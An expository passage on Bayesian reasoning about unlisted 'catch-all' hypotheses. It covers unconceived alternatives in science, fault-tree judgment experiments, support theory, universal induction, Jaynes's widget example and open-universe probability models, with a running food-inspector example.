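This is a good reply to someone who says that physicists in 1785 had no right to their beliefs. It is less helpful for setting the starting share, because the catch-all was strictly true in 1785, even if nobody had reason to suspect it. But the example does show that a missing hypothesis may do no harm. Knowing about relativity would not have changed the bridges that engineers built at the time. An agent that uses its share to decide when to ask for help should therefore count only the episodes in which the missing theory would have changed what people did.

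Rowbottom, in *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives*, raises the same worry without an induction from the past. He asks what entitles scientists to be confident that a theory's probability would hold up if someone thought of all the serious alternatives. He also gives a reason not to make the catch-all's starting share small on principle. Experiments sometimes confirm a theory that most people strongly doubted beforehand. In the early nineteenth century, for example, the wave theory of light led to the strange prediction of a bright spot in the middle of a round object's shadow, which experiment confirmed. If a doubted theory can start with a low probability, its alternatives, including the catch-all, must together start with a high one.

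Rowbottom then extends the argument from theories to other things scientists may have failed to think of, including observations, models, experiments and instruments. In one imaginary case, archaeologists in a world without rabbits find ancient murals full of ducks. When somebody digs up the remains of a rabbit, a previously unknown animal, the murals turn out to fit a theory that nobody could have stated before.

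His point about models matters more for the arithmetic. A theory usually needs a model to make definite predictions, and a good model may take a long time to appear. Mathematicians struggled for over a century with the equations that the French scientist Laplace derived for the tides, and nobody knew exactly what the theory predicted for a real ocean until computers made realistic solutions possible. The likelihoods of the listed theories can therefore be wrong as well. A poor fit may mean that the right theory is already on the list but lacks a good model, so a historian who took every poor fit as a sign of a missing theory would set the share too high.

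Neither Stanford's argument nor Rowbottom's supplies a figure. To get one, somebody would have to choose a set of questions before knowing how they turned out, such as every open question in a field's standard 1950 textbook, and count how many now have an accepted answer that the textbook did not mention. If 9 of 50 questions had such an answer, the starting share for a similar question today would be about 18%. Choosing the questions in advance avoids a bias towards famous revolutions. However, some answers accepted today are wrong, which makes the count too low, and a longer wait would probably turn up more surprises. Applying one field's share to another field would also need a separate argument.

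### When nobody can find an alternative

In *The No Alternatives Argument* (2015), Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger prove that, under certain assumptions, scientists' failure to find an alternative to a theory after looking hard for one counts in the theory's favour. The failed search must affect the theory's probability only through the number of alternatives that exist. Having fewer alternatives must make both the theory's success and a fruitless search more likely. The difficulty of the problem must be independent of the number of alternatives, and the agent must not already be certain of that number.

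The theorem says that a fruitless search should raise confidence in the theory, but not by how much. A simplified version for the inspector shows what the size depends on. Suppose she starts with a 20% probability that some unlisted explanation is the true one, and asks a team of colleagues to look for it. If it exists, they have a 70% chance of thinking of it. They come back with nothing. The probability of that outcome is 0.3 if the explanation exists and 1 if it does not, so

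share after the search = 0.2 × 0.3 ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 1) = 7%

Now suppose she is unsure how good the team is. She thinks they are equally likely to have a 70% success rate or a 5% one, which would make the problem nearly hopeless for them. If the explanation exists, they then have a 0.625 probability of failing to find it, so their failure lowers the share only to 13.5%. A second failure lowers it to 11%, whereas two failures by a team known to succeed 70% of the time would have lowered it to 2%. Failing twice suggests that the problem is beyond the team, so further failures by them would be only weak evidence that the explanation does not exist.

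If, as in Stanford's history, scientists have usually failed to think of the theory that later won, their chance of finding an alternative was low, and their failure to find one today is weak evidence that none exists. The inspector's office can at least measure this chance for its own staff by giving them old incidents with the established cause removed and counting how often they name that cause.

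The argument can lower a share that the agent already has, but it cannot set the initial 20%. It also works only if the agent has actually searched for other explanations. An inspector who has never tried to think of a third explanation learns nothing from not having thought of one.

### Asking people to judge "all other problems"

When there is no file and no suitable history, somebody has to set the starting share by judgment, and often nobody does. *Science and the Weighing of Evidence* (Sturrock, 1971) cites a book that gives estimated probabilities for six hypotheses about quasars (extremely bright, distant objects) but leaves out the possibility that all six are wrong.

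A well-known experiment suggests that people who do consider unlisted possibilities give them much too little probability. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied how the layout of a fault tree affects people's estimates. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches, and engineers use them to estimate the risk of accidents. The experiment's tree covered the reasons a car might fail to start.

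In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe asking college students to imagine 100 trips delayed by at least a minute because a car would not start, and to divide the delays among the branches of a tree of possible causes. One group of 93 students saw the full tree, which had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh called "all other problems". The instructions included a warning that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility. Two smaller groups got the same instructions but saw trees with three of the six named branches removed.

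Removing a branch does not remove the problems that belonged to it, so people who saw a shortened tree should have moved the delays from the missing branches to "all other problems". The researchers also tested professional car mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. The last column of the table shows the share that "other" would have received if people had ignored the missing branches and rescaled the remaining figures to add up to 100%.

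| Who judged, and which tree | People | Share given to "other" | Share that would cover the missing branches | Share from rescaling alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, full tree | 93 | 7.8% | – | – |
| Students, no starting system, ignition or mischief | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% | 12.8% |
| Students, no battery, fuel or engine | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% | 16.7% |
| Mechanics, full tree | 13 | 6.0% | – | – |
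| Mechanics, no starting system, ignition or mischief | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% | 9.7% |

In the first shortened tree, students gave "other" 14.0% when consistency required 46.8%. They would have given it 12.8% if they had ignored the missing branches, so they had done roughly what Bayes' rule does on an incomplete list. The mechanics moved about 40% of the missing delays to "other", compared with 16% for students who saw the same tree. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students, which seems a little too strong given these figures, although the groups of mechanics were very small. A second study repeated the main result and found that people who saw a shortened tree thought a car less likely to fail at all.

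Nobody measured how often cars really fail to start for each reason, so the experiment shows only that the groups' judgments were inconsistent with one another. Even the 7.8% that students with the full tree gave to "other" may have been too low. Either way, an agent that takes its starting share from a person's judgment has a problem, because the number depends heavily on which causes somebody happened to write down.

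Slovic and colleagues explain the result by availability, the tendency to judge something as likely when examples come easily to mind. A branch that isn't shown prompts no examples. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) compared this explanation with two others. People may be unsure which problems belong under which heading, or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included the important branches. To tell the explanations apart, Russo and Kolzow varied how believable the story behind the tree was and, separately, observed people coming up with causes.

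### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, gave a general account of such effects. In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has a certain amount of support, which is roughly how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of description A, as against its alternative B, is

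judged probability of A = support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B)

The central assumption is that spelling out what a description covers, called unpacking, usually increases its support. "Something other than a careless kitchen" has less support than "contaminated strips, a bad batch of meat, mixed-up samples, or something else", even though both may cover the same cases. Unpacking the alternative therefore lowers the judged probability of the hypothesis. The theory also predicts that people's probabilities for two complementary events will add up to 1, while their separate judgments of three or more events that cover every possibility will add up to more than 1. The reported experiments confirm the main predictions.

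In this theory, the catch-all is the description most likely to receive too little support, because an agent who has run out of ideas cannot unpack it. The natural remedy is to have people name some possible causes before they judge "other". This will raise their figure, but not necessarily to the right level, since people can also give too much to a long list of detailed possibilities. Tversky and Koehler found the distortion weaker when people judged frequencies than when they judged probabilities. Asking for frequencies is only a partial remedy, however, because the students in the car experiment were already judging frequencies, out of 100 delays.

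Professional training does not remove the effect either. In the study *Forecasting Trial Outcomes*, practising lawyers gave higher probabilities to outcomes described in more detail.

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggest that much of the problem comes from people's starting point. People typically begin by giving every listed category an equal share, they suggest, then adjust too little for what they know. "Other" would start at one seventh, or 14%, on the full car tree and at one quarter, or 25%, on the shortened trees. The students' answers rose from 7.8% to 14.0% and 22.7%, which would be consistent with too little adjustment from those starting points. In five studies, Fox and Clemen found that the bias shrank as people knew more about the subject, but that even leading experts in decision analysis showed it. They also argue that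 availability, unclear categories and guesses about what the experimenter wanted cannot fully explain it.

*Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* also illustrates this effect. A person asked whether Sunday will be the hottest day of next week may think of two possibilities and start from one half. If the question is instead whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day, the same person may think of seven days and start from one seventh.

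Sturrock proposes something close to this as a deliberate rule. He adds a catch-all to the listed hypotheses and asks everyone to make the priors as noncommittal as possible. With no other information, this means equal shares, so the inspector would give a third each to clean, careless and "something else". The rule is at least explicit, and it prevents the catch-all from disappearing. But if she splits "careless" into "careless with poultry" and "careless with eggs", the catch-all drops from a third to a quarter, although she has learned nothing about what lies outside her list.

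Very small judged shares are especially suspect. Slovic and colleagues asked people which of two causes of death was more common and what odds they would give on being right. People were right 73% of the time when they gave odds of 100 to 1, and 90% of the time when they gave odds of a million to 1 or more. These questions had only two possible answers, and a missing hypothesis is harder to notice than a wrong choice between two. An inspector who feels that the chance of "something else" is one in a million therefore has little reason to trust that feeling.

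A congressional committee blamed the 1976 collapse of the Teton Dam in Idaho on engineers who were certain they had solved the problems that came up during construction. Slovic and colleagues note that engineers typically did not even calculate a probability of failure for new dams, although about 1 in 300 fails when its reservoir first fills. Using that rate would have kept the engineers' probability of failure above zero, even though it could not have shown them what was wrong with the Teton Dam.

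### What each method assumes

The table applies each method to the inspector where it gives her a figure.

| Method | Starting share | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Good-Turing count, plus known causes left off the list | 1.6% | Future inspections resemble past ones, and somebody found the true cause each time |
| Dirichlet process | Depends on a | The number of causes seen only once carries no information |
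| Pitman-Yor process | Depends on a and d | New causes never run out |
| History of science | No agreed figure | Past questions resemble the present one, and somebody chose them before knowing the answers |
| No alternatives argument | Lowers an existing share, for example from 20% to between 7% and 13.5% | The chance that a search would find a missing explanation is known |
| Judgment of "all other problems" | Depends on the wording and length of the list | The person gives full weight to causes that nobody has named |
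| Equal shares | 33% | The number of listed hypotheses says something about what is not listed |

The count is clearly the best choice for the inspector, because her question concerns one inspection among many, her office has seen thousands, and its laboratory later finds out what happened. A physicist with a new theory of matter has none of these advantages, and so has to choose a share by judgment and can use the history of the field only to check that the share is not absurdly small. People in the car experiment gave "other" between a third and a half of what consistency required, so doubling or tripling a judged share would be a reasonable correction, though the evidence for it comes from a single question about cars.

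The inspector's two numerical answers, 1.6% and 33%, differ by a factor of about 30 in the odds. Two more positive dishes would roughly close that gap if "something else" made every strip positive, but no number of dishes would close it if "something else" made positives no more likely than a careless kitchen does.

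## Giving the catch-all a prediction and updating its share

Extra positive dishes can settle the matter only if "something else" makes a prediction, and the phrase alone predicts nothing. Barnard made this point with his question about the penny. Error Statistics' *G.A. Barnard*, a web page that reprints part of the 1959 discussion, gives his own answer. He thought nobody knows how likely heads is under "something else", and that a hypothesis has to be very well defined before anyone can use it to compute probabilities for the data.

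The inspector has to choose a value for x, the likelihood of her data under the catch-all, because if she leaves it open, the catch-all's share after five positives could be anything from zero to 98%. Any rule for x must spread a total probability of 1 over all the results she might get, so making some results more probable makes others less so. To compare the rules, suppose she gives the catch-all a starting share of 1%, near the 1.6% estimated from her office's file, and divides the other 99% equally between the clean and the careless kitchen.

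### Equal probability for every sequence

The simplest rule treats all possible records alike. Five dishes can produce 32 different sequences of positives and negatives, so each sequence gets 1/32, or 0.03125. The average likelihood on the list, A, is still 0.00016, which gives

share = 0.01 × 0.03125 ÷ (0.01 × 0.03125 + 0.99 × 0.00016) = 0.0003125 ÷ 0.0004709 = 66%

One argument for this rule starts from Michael Lew's comment on the Error Statistics page. He imagines ten coin tosses that come up HHTHTTTHHT and a demon who fixed exactly that result in advance. The demon hypothesis makes the data certain, and it presumably belongs to the catch-all. Lew would give it a prior of zero, but suppose an agent wants to keep it. There are 1,024 possible demons, one for each possible result, and with no reason to prefer any of them, the agent gives each an equal share of the catch-all. The demon who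 fixed the observed sequence then contributes 1/1,024 to the catch-all's likelihood, and the others contribute nothing. So the inspector should not set x to 1 just because some unknown hypothesis would have made five positives certain, since other unknown hypotheses would have made them impossible.

The rule makes the same predictions as a fair coin, even though it looks like an absence of opinion. An inspector who uses it has in effect added a third kitchen that infects half its dishes. Its prediction never changes, so after a hundred positives in a row it still gives the next dish an even chance of being positive. The rule also doesn't help when the missing kitchen resembles the listed ones. If the dishes come from the kitchen that infects 6.6% of them, then after 100 dishes, seven of them positive, the catch-all's share has dropped from 1% to about one in a billion billion, although both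 listed hypotheses are false. With enough dishes, the share would shrink toward zero for any true rate below about 34%.

### An average over all infection rates

A more flexible rule lets the rate of positives be anything from 0 to 100%, with every value equally plausible beforehand. If the rate is r, five positives have a probability of r⁵. Averaging over all rates gives

x = ∫₀¹ r⁵ dr = 1/6

share = 0.01 × 1/6 ÷ (0.01 × 1/6 + 0.99 × 0.00016) = 0.001667 ÷ 0.001825 = 91%

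The same calculation gives a probability of 1/(n + 1) for n positives in a row. If the first k dishes were all positive, this catch-all gives the next one a (k + 1)/(k + 2) chance of being positive, which is Laplace's rule of succession. Unlike the fair coin's, its prediction changes with the results. Each positive dish multiplies the odds on the catch-all by the catch-all's chance of a positive divided by the list's chance.

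| Positive dish | Chance under the average over rates | Chance under the list | Odds on the catch-all multiplied by | Share afterwards | Share afterwards if every sequence is equally probable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 10.5% | 4.8 | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| Second | 67% | 19.1% | 3.5 | 14% | 11% |
| Third | 75% | 20.0% | 3.8 | 39% | 24% |
| Fourth | 80% | 20.0% | 4.0 | 72% | 44% |
| Fifth | 83% | 20.0% | 4.2 | 91% | 66% |

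The first dish makes the careless kitchen far more probable than the clean one. This raises the list's prediction to 19.1%, so the second dish moves the odds less than the first did. Together the five dishes multiply the odds by about 1,042, from 1 to 99 up to about 10.5 to 1.

The rule also behaves sensibly when nothing is wrong. If she tests twenty dishes and finds four positives, as she should expect from a careless kitchen, the share falls from 1% to 0.44%. With x left open, the same record raised the upper end of the range to 99.8%. It also no longer matters whether she records the order of the results or only the count, because recording only the count multiplies every likelihood, including x, by the same number. That number is 4,845, the number of ways four positives can fall among twenty dishes.

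The average over rates also detects the 6.6% kitchen, though slowly. The catch-all's share reaches 43% after 100 dishes with seven positives, and 99.8% after 200 dishes with thirteen.

Barnard could fairly reply that this replaces a guess about x with a guess about rates. If the inspector thinks no fault could push the rate above 40%, and averages only over the range from 0 to 40%, then x is 0.4⁵ ÷ 6, or 0.0017, and the share after five positives is 9.7% instead of 91%. The wider range seems a better choice for a hypothesis meant to cover unforeseen causes, but that is a judgment the five dishes cannot confirm.

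### A model with memory

Averaging over rates assumes that the order of the results doesn't matter. A broader catch-all can drop this assumption by letting the chance of a positive depend on the results just before it. Such a model is nonparametric if the number of quantities it estimates can grow with the data, so that nobody has to decide beforehand how far back the dependence reaches. For example, half of the catch-all's weight could go to a version that uses no earlier results, a quarter to one that uses the previous dish's result, an eighth to one that uses the previous two, and so on. Each version averages over all rates separately for every combination of the earlier results it uses.

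With a memory of one dish, the first positive has a chance of 1/2, and the next four have chances of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5 because each follows a positive. Their product is 1/10. The version with no memory gives 1/6, a memory of two dishes gives 1/16, and the weighted average over all lengths of memory is about 0.12. The share after five positives is then 88%, so the extra breadth lowers it by only three percentage points.

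In return, the inspector can notice a change partway through. Suppose the first sixteen dishes test negative and the last four positive, as might happen if she opened a contaminated box of strips after the sixteenth. Under the average over rates, the catch-all's share is 0.44%, the same as for any other record with four positives in twenty. The model with memory raises the share to about 6%, mainly because the version with a memory of one dish makes the record twenty times as probable as the list does.

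Every additional pattern takes some weight from the others, though, so a broader model needs more data to recognize each one.

### The universal mixture

The broadest catch-all of this kind includes every hypothesis whose predictions a computer could calculate. The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed such a scheme in 1964, and Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that it essentially solves the problem of formalizing inductive inference. The scheme averages the predictions of all computer programs, giving a program of L bits a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight. Rathmanner and Hutter see this as a compromise between Epicurus's advice to keep every theory consistent with the observations and William of Ockham's advice to keep only the simplest.

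The mixture gives any data at least as much probability as each program does, multiplied by that program's weight. Suppose a program for "positive every time" takes ten bits. Its weight is 1/1,024, so x never falls below 1/1,024, however long the run of positives. The inspector's share is then at least 5.8% after five positives and at least 99.5% after ten. There is a similar lower bound on x for every computable pattern, including ones no human would think of.

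The program's length depends on the programming language. In a language where "positive every time" takes only three bits, the catch-all's share after five positives is at least 89%. The choice of language changes the odds on the catch-all by a limited factor, which a long record can outweigh. The inspector has tested only five dishes, so her result depends mostly on the language chosen.

A more serious limit is that no computer can calculate the mixture exactly, because some programs run forever without producing the next prediction and there is no general method for identifying them. Rathmanner and Hutter treat the mixture as a gold standard for practical methods to approximate.

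The mixture is also an odd choice for a catch-all because it already contains the listed hypotheses, since short programs can simulate both a 1% kitchen and a 20% kitchen. If the kitchen really is careless, the catch-all contains a copy of the true hypothesis, so its share stops falling at some level above zero. The agent could try to remove the listed hypotheses from the mixture, but no general procedure can decide whether two programs always give the same predictions. An agent that could compute the mixture would hardly need a list anyway, and Rathmanner and Hutter present the mixture as a complete method of induction.

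### When a tiny prior is not negligible

Many people would consider a starting share of 1% generous. Someone might give all unlisted explanations together one chance in a million and then leave them out of the calculation, assuming that they can't matter if the known theories' priors add up to nearly 1. Fitelson and Thomason (2008), in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories*, examine this practice, which they find in Bayesian accounts of the history of science, often without any argument for it.

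The likelihood of "T is false", where T is a theory, can be closely approximated using only T's most probable rivals. If we rank the rivals from most to least probable, we can keep rivals from the top until those left over have a combined prior smaller than a tiny fraction δ of the prior of "T is false". Each discarded rival would have added its prior times its likelihood to the probability of the evidence. Since no likelihood exceeds 1, this is at most its prior, so the discarded rivals together would have added less than δ times the prior of "T is false". The likelihood of "T is false" is the total added by all the rivals divided by that prior, so discarding these rivals changes it by less than δ.

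This doesn't protect the posterior of T. An error of one in a million is harmless when the correct likelihood is one half, but it is thirty times the correct likelihood when that is one in thirty million. Fitelson and Thomason construct an urn where the second case occurs. Somebody tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, starting again if 26 tosses produce none, and then fills the urn with 10¹⁵ balls. If heads came on the first toss, every ball carries an A except one, which carries a Z. If it came on the second toss, every ball carries a B except one Z, and so on through the alphabet. If it came on the 26th toss, every ball carries a Z. Theory A, that heads came on the first toss, has a prior of one half, and theory Z, that it came on the 26th, has a prior of about 1.5 in 100 million.

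Now somebody draws a single ball, and it is a Z. This was certain under theory Z and had one chance in 10¹⁵ under every other theory. Theory Z now has a probability above 99.99999%, while theory A has fallen to about 3 in 100 million. (The paper prints a figure ten times larger, but its own numbers give this one.) An agent that had discarded the three least probable theories, with a combined prior of about one in ten million, would still give theory A a probability of one half, because all the theories it kept gave the Z the same probability.

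Their other example uses invented evidence about the shape of the Earth. An agent gives the theory that the Earth is roughly a sphere resting on nothing a probability of 0.999999. Then all astronaut reports, photographs and measurements from space begin to show an object with four corners. The agent had given the theory that the Earth is a tetrahedron a probability of one in ten million, so low that nobody would have bothered to argue against it. After the new evidence, the sphere's probability falls to about one in a thousand. An agent who had omitted the tetrahedron would still give the sphere a probability of 0.99999.

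Fitelson and Thomason conclude that an agent may ignore very unlikely theories only if some theory in the calculation makes the evidence reasonably probable or every theory left out makes it reasonably improbable. They suspect that often in the history of science neither condition holds. Neither holds for the inspector. The best listed hypothesis gives five positives a probability of 0.032%, while contaminated strips, which the list omits, would make them certain.

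The conditions are too strict if taken literally. Any particular order of twenty results is improbable under every reasonable hypothesis, and the catch-all always contains the hypothesis that a demon arranged that order. Both conditions then fail even when the list is good. The more formal version of their argument avoids this by comparing the prior times the likelihood for what the agent leaves out and for what it keeps. For the catch-all, this means comparing τ × x with (1 − τ) × A, where τ is the starting share. Since x can't exceed 1, an agent who has no idea what x is can safely ignore the catch-all only while τ is much smaller than A. A starting share of one in a million could have grown to at most 0.6% after five positives, when A is 0.00016, and to at most 95% after ten.

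### A hypothesis kept in reserve

An improbable hypothesis can also gradually become the most probable one, as the physicist Edwin Jaynes showed in *Elementary Hypothesis Testing* (1995), a draft chapter of a textbook on probability. In his example, ten machines make one defective widget in six, and an eleventh makes one in three. A tester picks a box without knowing which machine filled it, so the probability that it came from the eleventh is 1 in 11. If fifty widgets in a row turn out defective, a calculation with only these two hypotheses makes it almost certain that the box came from the eleventh machine. Jaynes remarks that this conclusion defies common sense, and he compares a program that reasons this way to a small child who believes whatever it hears.

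To fix this, he adds a third hypothesis, with a prior of one in a million, that a machine has gone completely wrong and 99% of the widgets it makes are defective.

| Defective widgets in a row | One in six defective | One in three defective | 99% defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.9% | 9.1% | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 23.8% | 76.0% | 0.2% |
| 7 | 7.1% | 90.9% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 62.6% | 36.8% |
| 11 | 0.2% | 36.4% | 63.5% |
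| 15 | under 0.01% | 0.7% | 99.3% |

For the first seven widgets, the probability of the one-in-three batch rises almost as it would have without the third hypothesis. It then falls, and by the eleventh widget the third hypothesis, that the machine is broken, is more probable than not. Jaynes compares this hypothesis to a fire extinguisher, which plays no part until somebody needs it.

The broken-machine hypothesis can win in the long run only if at least 79% of the widgets are defective, because each defective widget multiplies its odds against the one-in-three batch by about 3, while each good one divides them by about 67. If half the widgets are defective, the calculation ends up assigning nearly all the probability to the one-in-three batch, which is false. Jaynes also considers a continuous range of defect rates, which would cover this case. If the million-to-one hypothesis averages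 over all rates instead of specifying 99%, it overtakes the others at the thirteenth defective widget in a row instead of the eleventh. That delay seems small for a hypothesis that also covers a rate of one half.

Jaynes, however, did not want such scepticism to be automatic. He thought that for most problems people want a program to accept what they tell it, and that a program whose scepticism was beyond their control could reject a startling but true and important report. He therefore left users to add the extra hypothesis themselves when there is a good chance that scepticism will be needed. Users give up some of this control with a general catch-all, since the inspector would begin to doubt her two listed kitchens after any sufficiently odd record. But a user can foresee the need for doubt only by first suspecting that the list is incomplete, and the catch-all is meant for cases where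 nobody has suspected this.

### Expecting the share to rise

Once the catch-all has a definite prediction, the laws of probability put a limit on what the agent can expect its share to do. Before the first dish, the inspector gives a positive result a probability of 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.105, or 10.9%. A positive would raise her share to 4.59%, and a negative would lower it to 0.56%. Weighting each possible share by its probability gives

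0.109 × 4.59% + 0.891 × 0.56% = 1%

This is the share she started with, and the same holds in general. Let x(D) be the probability of a result D under the catch-all, and P(D) its overall probability. The catch-all's share after D is τ × x(D) ÷ P(D). To average over all possible results, we weight each share by P(D), which cancels the division and leaves τ times the sum of x(D). That sum is 1, so the current share always equals the average of the possible updated shares, weighted by the agent's own probabilities for the results.

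An agent who expects the catch-all's share to be higher tomorrow should therefore raise it today. The share can still climb steadily when the list is wrong. Someone who knows that the strips are contaminated can confidently predict that the inspector's share will rise, but the inspector can't predict this herself without already believing more strongly in "something else".

The rule also shows why it would be a mistake, though a tempting one, for her to wait for each result and then say that "something else" would have made it certain. The catch-all's share would rise to 8.8% after one positive dish and to 1.1% after one negative dish. Neither result could lower it, but the average is supposed to be 1%. She would be giving the catch-all a probability of 1 for both a positive and a negative, so she has to fix its prediction before she sees the results.

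An exercise in *Elementary Hypothesis Testing* has a related result for listed hypotheses. If a box contains one defective widget in six, a zealot who wants to prove that it contains one in three has almost no chance of ever reaching odds of 100 to 1, even by testing millions of widgets. The odds start at 1 to 10, so the likelihood ratio in the zealot's favour would have to reach 1,000. That ratio is never negative, and it averages 1 at every stage when the one-in-six hypothesis is true, so by the averaging argument it has at most one chance in a thousand of ever reaching 1,000.

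### One more listed hypothesis?

A catch-all with a definite prediction has arguably stopped being a catch-all. The average over rates assumes that every dish has the same unknown chance of testing positive, independently of the others. That is a precise hypothesis, and Bayes' rule treats it exactly as it treats the careless kitchen. It leaves out many possibilities, such as strips that go bad halfway through the visit. The inspector could add a second catch-all for whatever the first one misses, but she would need a prediction for that too, and Barnard could ask his question again.

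Savage's answer, that a person has probabilities given "something else" just as for any other hypothesis, is still somewhat convincing. "Careless" is also a vague description that covers many kitchens, and the inspector reduced it to a single 20% rate so that she could calculate. On this view, x is a rough summary of what she expects to see if her list is wrong. It covers many unlisted possibilities, and she can use it without believing that any fixed rate produced the data.

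The two readings of the catch-all give the same numbers but support different actions. After five positives, the average over rates gives the next dish a 6/7 chance of testing positive, and including the listed hypotheses lowers that to 80%. If the catch-all is a hypothesis about the kitchen, the restaurant probably infects most of its dishes, and she should close it at once. If the catch-all only stands in for explanations she hasn't thought of, its 91% share is a reason to find out what else could be happening before she accuses anyone.

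Rathmanner and Hutter would probably see less of a problem here, since they hold that only good predictions matter for making decisions. Contaminated strips and a filthy kitchen do predict different laboratory results for an unused strip. But the inspector's catch-all spreads its probability only over the results of testing dishes, which can be the same under both explanations. The calculation of the 91% doesn't distinguish between them, so the decision to send the strips to a laboratory has to come from a separate rule about what to do when the share is high.

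## Allowing for unknown objects: open-universe models

It is hard to say what a catch-all predicts because it covers everything. Sometimes, though, an agent knows what kind of thing might be missing and is unsure only how many there are. The inspector may suspect that a supplier she has never heard of is delivering infected meat. She can't name the supplier, but she knows roughly how a bad supplier would affect the dishes. An open-universe probability model can represent this situation because it does not fix in advance which objects exist or how many.

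### Two assumptions in ordinary models

*Probabilistic Programming Concepts* (De Raedt and Kimmig, 2013) gives a small example of an ordinary model. A burglary (probability 10%) or an earthquake (20%) sets off a house alarm. Two neighbours, Mary and John, hear the alarm with probabilities of 70% and 40% respectively, and each telephones if they hear it. The probability that at least one of them calls is 23%. The model gives a call from a third neighbour zero probability because it contains only two neighbours.

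The closed-world assumption is that nothing exists except what the description mentions. Models that make this assumption usually also make the unique-names assumption, that two different names always refer to two different things. An agent that makes the second assumption can't consider whether the woman who rang on Monday and the woman who rang on Tuesday were the same person.

*BLOG* (Milch, Marthi, Russell and colleagues, 2005) introduced a formal language, short for Bayesian Logic, that drops both assumptions. A BLOG model gives a probability distribution over the number of objects of each kind, then the probabilities of each object's properties, and then those of the observations. Together these form a recipe for generating a world at random. As long as nothing in the recipe depends on itself, it defines a single probability distribution over worlds, which can contain different numbers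 of objects with no upper limit.

### An urn with an unknown number of balls

Ferris's *BLOG*, a set of lecture slides about the language, presents the standard example of an urn with an unknown number of balls, each equally likely to be blue or green. Somebody draws a ball, records its colour with a 20% chance of error, and puts it back. The problem is to infer how many balls the urn contains.

Arora, de Salvo Braz and colleagues (2012), in *Gibbs Sampling in Open-Universe Stochastic Languages*, use a version of the urn whose number of balls has a Poisson prior with a mean of 6. A Poisson distribution is a common choice for counts and has no upper limit:

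prior probability of n balls = 6ⁿ × e⁻⁶ ÷ n!

If b of the n balls are blue, a reading is blue with probability 0.2 + 0.6 × b ÷ n. To find the likelihood of ten blue readings, we raise this to the tenth power and average over the possible values of b. For an urn with one ball the likelihood is 5.4%, since the ball is blue half the time and a blue ball gives ten blue readings with probability 0.8¹⁰. For six balls it is 0.6%. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior for each number of balls.

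| Balls in the urn | Before any reading | After ten blue readings | After five blue and five green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 9.2% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 4.5% | 14.0% | 3.3% |
| 3 to 5 | 38.5% | 46.4% | 36.2% |
| 6 to 8 | 40.3% | 24.3% | 42.9% |
| 9 or more | 15.3% | 6.1% | 17.4% |

The figures exclude the empty urn, which the first draw rules out. Ten blue readings make a small urn more likely. The mixed record raises the odds of a second ball from 66:1 to about 466:1, although nobody can tell which draws came from which ball.

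Evidence can also raise the probability that the urn holds a ball nobody has drawn. Suppose that each ball has a number that the person drawing always reads correctly. If ten draws in a row produce the same ball, the probability that the urn holds any other is only 0.6%. If the eleventh draw then produces a different ball, the probability that there is another undrawn ball rises to 7.4%. In Dirichlet process models of unseen kinds, there are always more kinds to find, whereas here the agent can become nearly certain that it has seen every ball.

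In the 2012 paper, the balls in the urn have weights instead of colours. Each ball is equally likely to weigh anything from 0 to 100, and the scale has a typical error of 1. Readings of 61.8 and 60.8 are 22 times as likely if they came from one ball as if they came from two. If there are six balls, the odds of drawing the same one twice are 1 to 5, so these two readings alone give odds of 4.4 to 1, or 81%, that it was the same ball. For 61.8 and 64.4, the probability is 51%. Under the unique-names assumption, the modeller would have had to decide which readings came from the same ball before the agent saw any data.

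### Computing with worlds of different sizes

A short sum gives the answer for the urn, but most open-universe models are too large for that, so the usual method is sampling. A program moves at random between possible worlds so that, in the long run, it visits each one in proportion to its posterior probability. The fraction of time it spends in worlds with three balls estimates the probability that the urn holds three balls.

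Gibbs sampling is a popular version. The program picks one uncertain quantity, works out how probable each of its values is given everything else in the current world, and draws a new value accordingly. This assumes that every world contains the same quantities. Arora, de Salvo Braz and colleagues use a radar example to show what goes wrong when worlds contain different ones. An aircraft is either a helicopter or a fixed-wing plane, and only a helicopter has a rotor length, which affects the radar signal. If the program currently treats the aircraft as a plane, it has no rotor length to use in judging how probable a helicopter is.

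The program chooses an aircraft's type in three steps. It first keeps only the quantities that exist whatever the aircraft's type. It then builds one complete world for each type, drawing any missing quantities, such as a rotor length, at random. Finally, it chooses among these worlds according to how well they fit the evidence. Separate moves change the number of objects by adding or removing an aircraft that has no radar blips assigned to it.

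In the radar test, the new sampler reached the right answer in less than a second, while BLOG's existing sampler was still far from it after 30 seconds. On the urn with weights, the new method's only gain came from faster code, because the program could not yet apply Gibbs sampling to continuous quantities such as weight. Sampling gives approximate answers, and it may be hard to tell how long the program must run to get a good one.

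Ge, Juba and Nilsson (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes*, use a different method, which is guaranteed to run in polynomial time. It derives limits on probabilities, not exact values, from general rules about all objects. In one of their examples, whenever three people are in a love triangle, there is at least a 75% chance that two of them are at war. Everybody except Antony and Cleopatra is in a love triangle with those two, so everybody else, named or not, has at least a 75% chance of being at war with Antony.

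The number of people may be infinite, but the same rules apply to all unnamed people. If no rule mentions more than three people at a time, three made-up names can stand in for all the unnamed ones. The program searches for an algebraic proof that the rules contradict the opposite of the conclusion, and it limits the proof's complexity, which the paper calls its degree. For a fixed degree and a fixed number of people per rule, the running time is polynomial, so it grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.

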